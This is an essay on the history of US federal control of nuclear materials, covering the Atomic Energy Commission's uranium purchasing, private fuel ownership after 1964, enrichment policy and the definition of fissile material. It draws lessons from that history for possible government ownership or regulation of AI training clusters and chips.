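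The training cluster is the closest match to the production plant. Large clusters are in the United States, under Congress's jurisdiction, and a version of the bomb-scale exception could separate them from small ones. An official would multiply a cluster's speed by a reasonable period and compare the result with the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Some current proposals similarly set a size above which the state would own a cluster. The comparison would need frequent revision because better algorithms and hardware let developers reach the same capability at lower cost. A cluster that was safely below the limit one year could be above it the next, even if no chips were added.

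An AI equivalent of General Electric is harder to identify. At Hanford, General Electric both ran the machines and supplied the people who understood the process. In AI, these roles are often split between a cloud provider such as Oracle, which runs the data center, and a developer such as OpenAI, which decides what to train. If the government only bought the data center, it would have no more say over the developer's work than a private landlord has, unless the contract gave it that power.

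To get the control it had at Hanford, the government would have to hire the developer to train models on its behalf, pay the costs and keep the weights. An AI developer that accepted such terms would give up the right to sell its main product, whereas General Electric had no plutonium business to give up when it accepted them.

The government would also find a training cluster harder to direct than a diffusion plant. The Atomic Energy Commission could tell Union Carbide how much uranium 235 to make and check its output each month. It could not manage research that way. In its laboratories' basic research programs, it set spending limits for broad fields such as neutron physics and let the director and scientists choose the experiments. AI developers can predict some effects of adding compute, but they still have to decide which data, methods and experiments are worth trying. A federal cluster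 used to develop new models would therefore need a contract closer to those for the laboratories, and officials would have to leave many of the important decisions to the people they hired.

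## The Atomic Energy Commission as sole buyer of uranium ore

Congress left uranium mines in private hands in 1946, but the Atomic Energy Commission was in effect their only customer. The Commission owned the enrichment plants and every reactor of significant size, so a private buyer could do little with uranium except color ceramics, which the Commission also restricted. Miners could sell ore to licensed mills, which extracted the uranium as a concentrated powder, but until May 1958 the mills' contracts required them to deliver their whole output to the Commission. *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982) covers this market from its start in 1947 to the last federal purchase in 1970.

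### A market with one buyer

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. A seller who rejects the buyer's price can only keep the goods. But if the buyer pays everyone the same price, it may have to pay more for every pound in order to buy more. Suppose miners will sell 1,000 pounds of uranium at $8 a pound, or 1,100 pounds at $9. Buying the larger amount raises the total bill from $8,000 to $9,900, so the extra 100 pounds cost the buyer $19 each, though the miners receive only $9. A buyer trying to save money will therefore buy less than competing buyers would, and at a lower price.

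The Commission avoided part of this cost by paying mills different prices, so it could keep a high-cost producer in business without paying all the low-cost ones more. It based each negotiated price on the expected cost of the ore, the milling and the plant, plus a profit. The average price per pound ranged from $7.49 at a large mill in Ambrosia Lake, New Mexico, to $15.01 at a small, unconventional plant in Idaho.

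The Commission also decided who could enter the milling business. A company that wanted to build a mill had to show that it had enough ore, money and technical skill. Its contract set the mill's capacity and the most the Commission would buy. Contracts usually ran for at least five years so that the company could recover the cost of the plant. Most mills also had to buy some ore from independent miners, at no less than the Commission's published prices.

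One Utah company's experience shows how much power this gave the Commission. In 1957 the Commission stopped buying the company's ore directly and sent the company to a private mill. From 1958 the private mills refused to pay for the ore's vanadium, a metal used to strengthen steel. The company asked the Commission to buy its ore again, to let it build its own mill, and to let it sell to another mill that would pay the full price. The Commission refused all three requests. The company kept selling on the worse terms and later sued. A federal court awarded it payment for the part of the ore that had met the published specifications.

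### The price of a truckload

In 1947 the Commission worried more about running short of uranium than about paying too much. The bomb project had bought about 10,000 tons of uranium oxide, mostly from the Belgian Congo and Canada. Only about 15 percent was American. On the Colorado Plateau, the high desert where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet, 55 men worked in 15 mines that produced both vanadium and uranium.

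In April 1948 the Commission began publishing guaranteed prices in a series of circulars. Circular 1 set a ten-year minimum price for ore with at least 10 percent uranium oxide. Circular 2 offered a $10,000 bonus for 20 tons of 20 percent ore from a place nobody had mined before. Hardly any American ore came close to either grade. Circular 5, issued in 1949 and revised in 1951, mattered to most miners because it covered the ordinary ores of the Colorado Plateau and paid for grades as low as 0.10 percent. Scott and Heppenstall (1958), in *Atomic Energy*, a legal study of the program, suggest that the Commission required such rich ore elsewhere because it did not know what prospectors would find and preferred to negotiate. In practice it used the uranium prices in Circular 5 almost everywhere.

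*Uranium Hints For The Prospector And Miner* (Simmons, 1954) lists the main payments. A truck might carry 10 tons of ore 60 miles to the Commission's station at Monticello, Utah. If the ore contains 0.30 percent uranium oxide and 0.50 percent vanadium oxide, close to the average there, the load holds 60 pounds of uranium oxide and 100 pounds of vanadium oxide.

| Payment under the revised Circular 5 | Calculation | Amount |
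|---|---|---|
| Base price | 60 pounds at $3.50 | $210 |
| Premium for each pound above 4 pounds per ton | 20 pounds at $0.75 | $15 |
| Development allowance | 60 pounds at $0.50 | $30 |
| Vanadium | 100 pounds at $0.31 | $31 |
| Haulage allowance | 10 tons for 60 miles at $0.06 | $36 |
| Total | | $322 |

For a new mine, Circular 6 added a bonus of $3.50 a pound for ore of this grade, which brought the total to $532. The bonus applied to a mine's first 10,000 pounds, so it could reach $35,000, and it was worth far more to most prospectors than the $10,000 prize.

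The Commission paid nothing for ore that fell just short of 0.10 percent, and it kept the ore to cover the cost of weighing and testing. Scott and Heppenstall thought a court would almost certainly strike this rule down. They pointed out that the Commission was rejecting the ore as worthless while accepting it as payment.

They also reported, early in 1958, that nobody had ever claimed the $10,000 prize. On April 9, two days before the offer expired, the Lisbon Uranium Corporation delivered a truckload of ore from its property near Moab, Utah. The load weighed about 22 tons and contained nearly 23 percent uranium oxide. The company received $61,016.72, including the only prize the Commission ever paid.

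Miners in new districts also needed somewhere to take their ore. The Commission opened buying stations in places that looked likely to support a mill. Once a mill opened, the Commission closed the station and sold the stockpiled ore to the mill. It bought about 3.4 million tons of ore at these stations between 1949 and 1965. With other agencies, it also improved more than 1,200 miles of road and sent several hundred geologists to look for deposits. Government explorers found about 1 million tons of ore, while private prospectors, who had a guaranteed buyer, found about 80 million.

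### The boom

The Commission's domestic purchases rose from 67 tons of uranium oxide in 1947 to 17,637 tons in 1960, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Statistical Data of the Uranium Industry* (1970). Companies built 32 mills for the program, and 27 were running in 1961. By the end of 1970 the Commission had bought about 174,000 tons from American producers for just under $3 billion. The average price peaked at $12.35 a pound in the year to June 1953, when the Commission still depended on small and costly producers. It fell to $8 in the mid-1960s.

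Clerks, farmers and retired people spent their weekends prospecting for uranium. One maker of Geiger counters, which detect radiation, told a newspaper in 1954 that its sales had risen 500 percent in a year, according to the Library of Congress' *Prospecting for Uranium*. Few amateurs made money, because a profitable mine usually needed more equipment than one person could afford.

Charles Steen, a geologist from Texas, was an exception. He had been living in poverty with his family in the Utah desert when he drilled into rich ore southeast of Moab in July 1952. Moab's population quadrupled in less than three years. Steen built a mansion above Moab and helped found the company that opened the town's uranium mill in 1956. The Commission eventually bought 38.5 million pounds of uranium oxide from that mill. Steen sold his uranium business in 1962, lost much of his money in other ventures and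 went bankrupt in 1968.

### The cutback

In May 1956 the Commission promised to keep buying uranium through 1966. From April 1962 it would pay a flat $8 a pound for everything American mills produced from American ore, up to 500 tons a year from any one mine. The Commission wanted prospectors to keep looking for ore, but it had fixed the price and let sellers largely decide how much it bought. Known ore reserves more than doubled in 1956, mostly because of discoveries around Ambrosia Lake. On October 28, 1957, the Commission's director of raw materials announced that expanding production was no longer in the government's interest.

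The announcement ruined the plans of Northwest Uranium Mines, a company that investors had started in 1955 with about $100,000. The company bought a small airplane, searched for radiation around Spokane, Washington, and found a deposit of more than 600,000 tons of low-grade ore. It sent the Commission a detailed plan for a processing plant on October 9, 1957, 19 days before the policy changed. The Commission never took up the plan, and Northwest sued for $5 million in lost profits.

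The lawsuit raised the question of whether the government could withdraw a guarantee after people had spent money because of it, which Scott and Heppenstall had discussed. In 1957 a court had treated Circular 1 as a binding offer, though the miner in that case lost because its ore did not qualify. Scott and Heppenstall thought a miner who had explored but delivered nothing would have to rely on an uncertain doctrine under which courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone acted on it. Northwest tried that argument and lost in 1966. The court agreed that the Commission had been the only market, but said a change of policy was a risk the investors had taken.

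In November 1958 the Commission began to control quantity as well. After March 1962, it would buy only uranium from ore that miners had already developed by November 1958, and it gave each eligible property a quota. Owners applied for more than 2,500 properties and received 800 quotas. Many small mines could not survive on theirs, so in 1962 the Commission let about 600 of them sell up to 20,000 pounds a year each, with a combined limit of a million pounds.

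The Commission allowed private sales from May 1958, subject to a licence, but no producer made one until 1966. There were few power reactors to sell to, and the Commission still supplied their fuel.

By 1962, private demand was clearly going to be too small to support the industry when the purchases ended in 1966. The Commission then offered mills a "stretch-out". A mill that put off delivering a million pounds until 1967 and 1968 could sell the Commission another million in 1969 and 1970. For uranium from a mill's own mines, the price in those last two years was 85 percent of its production cost plus $1.60 a pound, up to a maximum of $6.70. A mill with costs of $4 a pound would receive $5, while one with costs of $7 would receive $6.70 and lose 30 cents on every pound. Eleven companies accepted.

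The Commission's domestic purchases fell to 6,184 tons in 1969, about a third of the peak. The mill at Gunnison, Colorado, had closed after little more than four years, and only ten mills held contracts to the end of the program. Employment in uranium mines and mills fell from more than 8,000 in early 1958 to about 6,400 at the start of 1970. Moab also had potash mining and tourism, but Uravan, Colorado, and Jeffrey City, Wyoming, were company towns that depended almost entirely on uranium. A commercial boom revived the industry in the 1970s, but the industry collapsed in the 1980s, and both towns emptied.

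### Radon in the mines

Uranium decays through a series of elements that includes radon, a radioactive gas. Radon seeps from the rock into the air of a mine and decays into solid particles, which lodge in miners' lungs and irradiate the tissue. Fans and air shafts can keep radon at much lower levels, but many mines on the Colorado Plateau had poor ventilation or none.

The U.S. Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950 and eventually followed more than 4,000 of them. To get into the mines, its researchers agreed not to alarm the workers, and they did not properly warn the miners of the danger. By the early 1960s, the researchers had found a clear excess of lung cancer. Later follow-ups found that white miners had died of lung cancer at roughly four to six times the expected rate, and Navajo miners at about three times. Few Navajo miners smoked heavily, so cigarettes could not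 account for their deaths.

Many Navajo men worked in the mines because much of the ore lay on or near their reservation. According to the Library of Congress, miners worked in hazardous conditions, lacked safety equipment and were poorly informed about the risks. It says full federal safety standards for the mines came in 1971, the year after the Commission stopped buying ore. In 1990 Congress apologized to the miners and offered $100,000 to those with certain lung diseases, or to their surviving families. Congress added mill workers and ore haulers in 2000, let the program lapse in 2024, and renewed it in 2025 for people who had worked in the industry as late as 1990.

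The Commission maintained that it had no authority over safety inside private mines, since its licensing powers over source material began only once the ore had left the ground. But as the only buyer, it could have refused ore from mines without adequate ventilation. It already required companies that handled beryllium, a toxic metal, to meet exposure limits as a condition of working for it.

The commission could also have paid for fans to ventilate the mines, using the development allowance as a model. The original 1949 schedule, which Bryant printed in a Utah newspaper column, required larger sellers to prove that they had spent that allowance on exploration or development. A ventilation allowance of the same size, 50 cents a pound, would have added about $174 million, or 6 percent, to the program's total cost.

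As the sole buyer, the Commission was well placed to protect the miners. It could demand safer mines without losing suppliers to a less demanding rival, as one of several competing buyers might have. But it had less reason to do so than an independent regulator, because its main task in the early 1950s was to get more uranium quickly, and closing dangerous mines would have reduced supply. That excuse became much weaker after 1957, when the Commission was offered more uranium than it wanted. The Labor Department finally set a radon limit in 1967 under a law on working conditions at federal contractors, the same power the Commission had neglected as a buyer.

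The low price of ore also left out the cost of cleaning up radioactive waste. Mills left piles of it behind, and builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used some of it in construction. Congress began paying for repairs there in 1972. Albrethsen and McGinley counted about 24 abandoned processing sites on the government's cleanup list in 1982.

### A federal buyer of AI chips

The federal government is a minor customer for AI chips. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the Energy Department uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The Colossus 2 data center has as much computing power as more than 30 El Capitans. In October 2025 the department announced plans for a machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, but that would supply only about a sixth as much compute as Colossus 2. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own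 most of the world's AI compute, and since most of their chips are only a few years old, their share of recent purchases must be similarly large. Secret purchases by intelligence agencies would have to be enormous to make the government a comparable buyer.

A guaranteed federal price would therefore affect chips much less than it affected uranium. Suppose companies are paying $30,000 for a chip. If the government guarantees $20,000, nobody will sell to it. If it offers $35,000, it will get chips, but mostly by taking them from other customers, because the factories are already busy.

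The guarantee would be more useful to a company deciding whether to build a factory. A plant that opens in 2030 might face a slump, and a federal promise to buy part of its output at a minimum price would reduce that risk, much as five-year contracts did for uranium mills. The government could also pay extra for chips from American factories with higher costs, as it paid extra for uranium from Idaho. But chipmakers can already get long-term orders from private customers, so the promise would matter most if those customers became nervous about future demand.

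A price guarantee would not let the government decide who else could have chips. To do that, it would have to ban private purchases, and then either buy about as many chips as all the cloud companies combined or let the industry shrink. Even then, it would have less bargaining power than the Commission had. In the year to June 1957, 727 shippers sold uranium ore, and they needed a licence to export it. A federal chip buyer would deal mainly with Nvidia and a few other designers and, through them, with TSMC, which could sell to customers outside the United States.

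The government would also find it harder to deal with a surplus of AI chips. When the Commission bought more uranium than it needed, it could store the rest, and uranium oxide from 1960 was just as useful in 1970. Stored AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years, so a government that guaranteed to buy them would have to use them quickly or accept the loss.

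## Why mandatory ownership ended in 1964 while control continued

By the early 1960s the Commission had more uranium than it needed for weapons, and it expected to finance the fuel for a growing private power industry. In March 1963 it asked Congress to let companies own special nuclear material, the law's term since 1954 for enriched uranium and plutonium. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on August 26, 1964.

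### What the 1964 Act changed

The U.S. Congress (1964) repealed section 52, which had made all special nuclear material federal property, and ended the government's title to any material it owned only because of that section. The government kept the material it had made or bought, including the fuel it was leasing to utilities.

Congress also deleted the 1954 findings that relied on federal ownership. It kept the findings about interstate commerce and public safety, which applied equally to privately owned fuel.

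A company still needed a licence to acquire, possess, transfer, import or export fissile material, and Congress added "own" to the list of activities that required one. The Commission had to refuse a licence if it found an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or a threat to the common defense. Congress stated in section 20 that nothing in the Act reduced the government's existing authority to regulate nuclear materials and plants. The Commission could still requisition material, though it now had to pay for fuel that a utility owned.

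Power companies moved from leasing to owning in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 26, 1964 | Companies may own special nuclear material under licence, or go on leasing it |
| January 1, 1969 | The Commission may begin enriching customers' own uranium for a fee |
| December 31, 1970 | Last day for new fuel leases to power reactors, and for guaranteed federal purchases of their plutonium |
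| June 30, 1973 | Existing leases end, and operators must buy the fuel or return it |

Within nine years, these companies went from being forbidden to own fuel to being required to own it. The deadlines did not apply to university research reactors, to which the Commission could still lease or give material.

The Act also changed who could profit from plutonium. The Commission no longer had to pay the old "fair price". It had to offer a guaranteed price only until the end of 1970, and that price could not exceed the plutonium's value as reactor fuel. A utility could instead keep its plutonium or sell it to another licensee. With the Commission's consent, it could also use its fuel as collateral for a loan.

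### Why the Commission gave up title

The Commission's main reason for wanting to end mandatory ownership was money. In its annual report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated that mandatory ownership would have tied up $3 billion or $4 billion of government money in fuel for power reactors by 1980. By comparison, the Commission's entire program cost $2.7 billion in the 1964 fiscal year.

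Utilities would have to raise that money instead. The Commission expected this to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, depending on how cheaply a company could borrow. The Oyster Creek plant, which a New Jersey utility had just begun building, was to produce 515,000 kilowatts. If it ran for 7,000 hours a year, buying its fuel would add $720,000 to $1.4 million a year to its costs. The Commission thought that in the 1970s competition among fuel suppliers would cancel out the increase.

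Industry representatives supported the bill anyway. According to Montange, the Commission also believed that private ownership would give utilities at home and abroad more assurance about their fuel and so encourage them to build reactors. A utility that leased its fuel depended on a federal agency's terms for as long as its reactor ran.

Johnson gave a more general reason in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), calling the ownership requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry." He did not suggest that the material had become less dangerous, and he promised that the government would keep the necessary control over it. Congress had called government title essential to national defense ten years earlier, but by 1964 the Commission, which was responsible for the bomb material, was itself asking to end mandatory government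 ownership.

### The uranium producers' objection

The objection that most shaped the Act came from American uranium companies. They had reason to want private buyers, since federal purchases were due to end in 1970, but a utility that could buy its own uranium could also buy it abroad. At hearings in the summer of 1963 and in June 1964, producers warned of cheap Canadian deposits and of South African mines that produced uranium as a by-product of gold. Most producers wanted Congress to keep foreign uranium out of the American market, though those that owned deposits abroad did not.

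The Commission offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until July 1975. It expected that by then civilian demand would reach about 8,000 tons a year, enough to support the domestic mines. Dean McGee, the head of the Kerr-McGee mining and oil company, replied that a statement of the Commission's present intentions was not enough to justify long-term investment. Miners had already seen the Commission change its buying policy in 1957. Representative Chet Holifield, the vice chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, invited McGee to draft an amendment.

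Congress adopted the main part of McGee's draft, which, to the extent necessary to maintain "a viable domestic uranium industry", barred the Commission from enriching foreign uranium for American reactors. The State Department had warned that such a limit might conflict with American trade policy. The committee answered that the government was only setting conditions on a service it provided.

McGee saw two gaps in this protection. The limit would lapse if the government sold its enrichment plants, and utilities could import enriched uranium. He proposed further language to close both, but the Commission said it already had the necessary powers, and the committee left the language out.

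The second gap became important after the Commission decided in 1974 to phase out the limit and producers began asking for it back in 1981. In 1985 the Energy Department, which had taken over the enrichment program, declared that the industry had not been viable in 1984. It still refused to restore the limit, arguing that utilities would buy enriched uranium overseas instead. By then the government held that it had no authority to refuse import licences to protect the industry. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Huffman v. Western Nuclear* that the department did not have to impose a restriction that would not make the industry viable.

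### Toll enrichment

Once utilities could own uranium, they needed someone to enrich it. Under toll enrichment, a utility bought natural uranium from a mining company, delivered it to a federal plant and paid a fee for enrichment.

Suppose a utility wanted 1 kilogram of uranium containing 3 percent uranium 235, and the plant left 0.2 percent in the waste. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent. If the utility delivers *F* kilograms, the waste weighs *F* − 1 kilograms, and the uranium 235 going in must equal the uranium 235 coming out:

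0.711*F* = 3 + 0.2(*F* − 1)

This gives *F* = 2.8/0.511, or about 5.5 kilograms. Enrichers charge by the separative work unit, which measures the effort needed to separate a given feed into a given product and waste. This order takes about 4.3 units. In September 1967 the Commission announced a price of $26 a unit, so the fee would have been about $112.

Since 1954 companies had been able, in principle, to apply for a licence to own an enrichment plant, but none had built one. The Commission already had three gaseous diffusion plants, which were built for weapons and had spare capacity. In 1964 President Johnson ordered cuts that would bring enriched uranium output 40 percent below earlier plans by 1968. The Commission estimated in 1973 that a new plant would cost about $1.5 billion and take eight years to build.

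The federal price also discouraged competitors. While much of the enrichment plants' capacity was idle, the Commission charged customers only part of the depreciation and interest on the plants and assigned the rest to national defense. Customers would pay the full amount once the plants reached 75 percent of capacity. In 1969 President Nixon asked the Commission to run the plants more like a business so that the government could eventually sell them. The Commission proposed prices that included the profit a private company would need, but Congress blocked the plan in 1970 by requiring prices based on recovering the government's costs. A private enricher would therefore have had to compete with a supplier whose prices didn't include a profit.

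The government tried again in the 1970s to bring in private owners. In December 1975, *Statement of Dr. Robert C. Seamans, Jr* (Seamans, 1975) presented President Ford's plan for companies to own and operate future enrichment plants. Seamans headed the agency that had taken over the Commission's enrichment program earlier that year. The plan failed, and the government went ahead with a new plant of its own.

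### The failure of the enrichment monopoly

Under most of the Commission's first toll contracts, customers agreed to buy what a particular reactor needed, with no minimum, so a utility whose reactor fell behind schedule could take less. In 1973 the Commission told Congress that American nuclear capacity would reach 1.2 million megawatts by 2000 and that the country might need six new enrichment plants by 1985. It began requiring customers to commit eight years in advance, both to find out who would use the new plants and to encourage private companies to build them.

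The Commission also set deadlines for signing contracts. Customers who would need their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had to sign by mid-1974. A reactor is useless without fuel, and fuel costs little compared with the reactor, so utilities ordered as much as they could need. By the end of June 1974 they had requested fuel for 257,000 megawatts of reactors, on top of the 107,000 megawatts already under contract. The Commission then stopped taking orders.

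Foreign governments responded by building their own plants. France led one consortium, Eurodif, and West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands owned another, Urenco. Montange accepts that foreign competition may have been inevitable, but argues that the Commission sped it up by turning customers away.

Most of the planned reactors were never built. American utilities ordered two in 1978 and none in the years that followed. The Energy Department's forecasts turned out to be about ten times too high, and it later admitted that they had been unrealistic. Utilities with enriched uranium they didn't need sold it for less than the department charged. In 1985 enrichment plants outside the Soviet bloc could supply 41.5 million separative work units a year, nearly twice the demand, and the United States had about three-quarters of the excess capacity.

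The department had also promised to pay for electricity whether or not it used the power. *Data on DOE Uranium Enrichment Power Contracts and the Cost of Power*, a 1983 report from the GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department planned to take about 34 percent less power over the next decade than it had contracted to buy from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. The department expected to pay the TVA about $1.2 billion for power it would never use. It also abandoned a half-built centrifuge plant in Ohio after spending $2.7 billion, because finishing it would have cost at least another $4 billion.

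Customers could pay these costs or buy elsewhere. The department estimated that it had lost 20 contracts since 1979, worth more than $5 billion. In October 1985 it cut its price to $125 a unit, but Urenco's costs were only about $90. The next year the department announced that it would write off $4 billion of the government's $7.5 billion investment in enrichment. GAO considered the write-off illegal because Congress had required the program to recover its costs. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment* (1987) put the unrecovered costs at $8.8 billion.

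Montange was not a neutral critic, because he had advised uranium suppliers who were in dispute with the department. But the department's own figures show the size of the forecasting error. The department was also slow to correct it, and was still building the centrifuge plant in 1983, when private stockpiles already held four to five years' worth of fuel.

In 1992 Congress turned the enrichment program into a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the government sold to investors in 1998. The new owners leased the two remaining diffusion plants from the Energy Department. Wald's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* reports that USEC failed to develop either centrifuges or laser enrichment, closed its old plants and went bankrupt, and that American utilities came to rely heavily on Russia. Congress has since provided $2.72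 billion to support new enrichment capacity.

Privatization explains only part of the failure. Wald blames it because companies could not bear the financial and political risks of the business. But investors also bought a company whose plants used about ten times as much electricity as centrifuges, and the government had already spent billions of dollars without replacing those plants.

### Community ownership in Europe

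European governments made a different choice when they founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) reads: "Special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." But under article 87, anyone who has properly obtained the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards (checks against diversion to weapons), health and safety rules, and a Community agency's right to buy the material.

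A French utility therefore has most of what an owner normally wants, even though the Community holds title, whereas an American utility before 1964 was much more like a tenant.

| | United States, 1954 to 1964 | United States from mid-1973 | Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned power reactor fuel | Federal government | Utility | The Community |
| What the utility could do with it | What its lease and licence allowed | Use or sell it, under licence | Use and consume it without limit, under the treaty's rules |
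| Who enriched uranium | Federal government | Federal government, until 1998 | Mainly consortia of national governments |

The Community's title is also weak because it covers only material subject to safeguards. An advisory panel that the Atomic Energy Commission appointed in 1966, chaired by the nuclear researcher Ralph Lumb, noted that a member state could withdraw material for defense purposes if it gave notice (report in Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *AEC Omnibus Legislation 1969*, 1969). The Community would apparently then lose its title just when the material became most dangerous.

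Government ownership, licensing and a monopoly on production can therefore exist separately. The United States ended mandatory government ownership in 1964, lost its monopoly abroad in the 1970s and sold its enrichment business in 1998, but it still licenses everyone who holds the material.

### Whether title had been necessary

Events after 1964 suggest that government ownership had added little to security. The government kept its licences, inspections and criminal penalties, and utilities used the same fuel in the same reactors. Article 2 of the Euratom Treaty also lists supervision against diversion and the exercise of ownership as separate tasks.

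But the government may have been able to give up title safely only because it had learned from 18 years of ownership how to track the material. *Material Control and Accounting*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates civilian nuclear material, supports this view. The Atomic Energy Commission had a financial duty to keep track of the valuable property it lent out, and it set up accounts much like a bank's. The NRC uses modified versions of those procedures to look for theft.

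Lumb's panel, which reported in March 1967, found that the Commission had developed most of the controls it needed for contractors that worked at its expense. But for licensees, the Commission had relied until recently on the high value of the material and the threat of prosecution. It assumed that a company would look after something so expensive, especially if it had to pay for any loss.

If a company lost leased uranium, its payment would cover the Commission's financial loss but would not address the danger that a thief could use the uranium in a bomb. The panel advised the Commission to base physical protection on the material's strategic importance as well as its price. It also warned that a commercial market might create a black market, and that a thief with no intent to harm the United States faced at most five years in prison.

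The Commission tightened its rules for licensees after mandatory government ownership ended. From February 1967, anyone licensed to hold more than 5 kilograms of uranium 235, uranium 233 or plutonium had to keep written accounting procedures and take inventory at least once a year. In May the Commission announced a new division to oversee all material in licensees' hands. According to *AEC Regulatory Organization for Safeguarding Special Nuclear Material Possessed by Licensees*, this included material the government still owned.

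The panel had received assurances that nobody had diverted material from domestic programs. It did not independently check how well the Commission and its licensees followed the rules, so the assurances are limited evidence that the older controls had worked.

Government title helped create the accounting system, but the federal monopoly on production probably mattered at least as much. Almost all the enriched uranium in private hands had come from a federal plant, so the Commission had a record of where it first went. It would have had that record even if it had sold the uranium from the start. Title and the monopoly existed together for 18 years, so we cannot tell from the American experience exactly how much each contributed. Still, that experience shows that a government can strengthen its controls after giving up title.

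A government that took title to AI chips today would start without such records, because private companies have already sold and installed the chips. It could require owners to register their chips without first buying the chips from them. Leasing the chips back would give officials a financial reason to keep the register accurate, but they would mainly track the chips' location and value. The Commission's accounts had the same weakness, since they recorded the uranium's value more carefully than its danger.

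Toll enrichment suggests another arrangement, in which a federal data center could train a company's model for a fee, using the company's data and code, and let the company keep the weights. The government would decide who used the machines without taking over the company's main product. But the Commission could set terms for utilities only until Eurodif and Urenco offered an alternative, and AI developers already have other suppliers. A federal data center would also face the forecasting problem that ruined the enrichment program, and its equipment would lose value much faster than a diffusion plant.

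## Defining the controlled item by isotope or by chip performance

Federal title to fissionable material was automatic, so a laboratory had to be able to determine for itself whether its uranium belonged to the government. Congress made that possible by defining the material by its isotopes, which a technician could check with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. The closest American law comes to defining an AI chip is in the export controls, which rely on measures of performance that officials have changed repeatedly since 2022.

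### What the 1946 Act covered

In section 5(a) of the Act, the U.S. Congress named two fissionable materials, "plutonium" and "uranium enriched in the isotope 235". It let the Commission add any other material it found "capable of releasing substantial quantities of energy through nuclear chain reaction". Anything artificially enriched with one of these materials also counted as fissionable material, so nobody could escape the Act by mixing plutonium into natural uranium.

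Congress excluded source material from the definition of fissionable material. Source material meant uranium, thorium and anything else the Commission, with the President's approval, found "peculiarly essential" to making fissionable material. Without this exclusion, natural uranium might have qualified as fissionable material, because it can sustain a chain reaction in a graphite reactor.

The Act set no minimum enrichment, so the federal government owned any uranium that a plant had enriched above the natural level of 0.711 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 0.8 percent is useless for a bomb, but the government owned it on the same terms as uranium at 90 percent.

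There was a technical reason to set the threshold so low: most of the work of enrichment comes early. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium 238 for each atom of uranium 235. Enriching it to 4 percent, enough for most power reactors, reduces that number to 24. This takes roughly three-quarters of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, so the holder of a large stock of reactor fuel has only about a quarter of the work left to produce bomb material.

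In 1954 Congress renamed the category special nuclear material and added uranium 233, which reactors make from thorium. It also made the list harder to extend. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could add a material on its own authority. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the Commission must now also find that the addition serves the common defense and security. The President must agree in writing, and Congress must normally have thirty days in session to consider the change.

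The NRC, which inherited this power over civilian material, has never used it. The most likely candidate is neptunium 237, a by-product of reactor operation. In 1992 the government declassified the fact that neptunium could fuel a bomb, and in 1999 the International Atomic Energy Agency began monitoring separated neptunium. Neither step made it special nuclear material under American law, so the list of named materials has still grown by only one since 1946.

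### The 20 percent line

Federal law today also distinguishes highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 percent or more, from low-enriched uranium, which is below that level. The distinction goes back to the mid-1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission began supplying fuel for research reactors abroad. Its first agreements, in 1955, typically limited a partner country to 6 kilograms of uranium 235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. The Commission soon relaxed the enrichment limit for some reactors, including the Dutch reactor at Petten, which leased fuel enriched to about 90 percent.

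A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 93 percent can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms. At 20 percent, the sphere must weigh several hundred kilograms, which would make a bomb very unwieldy. But the required mass rises smoothly as enrichment falls, with no jump at 20 percent. In 2024 the physicist Richard Garwin and four colleagues argued that a country could build a usable weapon from uranium enriched to just below the 20 percent limit, a fuel that several companies want to use in new reactors. They suggested lowering the limit to 10 or 12 percent.

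The 20 percent enrichment line affects exports and security, but it has never determined who owned uranium. The NRC requires the strictest protection for sites with at least 5 kilograms of uranium 235 in highly enriched form, less for material enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, and less again below 10 percent. If Congress accepted Garwin's argument, some reactor companies would need more guards, but the uranium would keep the same owners. Even when the government owned all the material, it could revise its judgement of how dangerous a given enrichment was without affecting anyone's property.

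### Why the isotope boundary has lasted

Uranium 235 makes up almost the same share of natural uranium everywhere. In 1972 French analysts noticed a batch in which it made up 0.7171 percent of the atoms instead of the usual 0.7202 percent, a shortfall of less than one part in 200. They traced the batch to a deposit at Oklo in Gabon, where natural chain reactions had consumed some of the uranium 235 about two billion years earlier. A laboratory that can detect so small a difference can easily tell natural uranium from enriched uranium.

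The material also does not become obsolete. Uranium 235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a kilogram enriched in 1950 is just as usable today. Bomb designers have learned to use less of it but have not found a common element that can replace it.

For fissile material, the law measures the property that makes it dangerous. A supplier who dilutes enriched uranium to get around a limit also makes it less useful in a weapon. Chip designers, however, can reduce the performance figure that officials measure while keeping, or even improving, others that customers value.

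### How officials measure a chip

The main measure in the export rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed times the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by length roughly cancels the difference. The A100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992.

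If the results differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high by assuming the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, but officials use the figure without that assumption.

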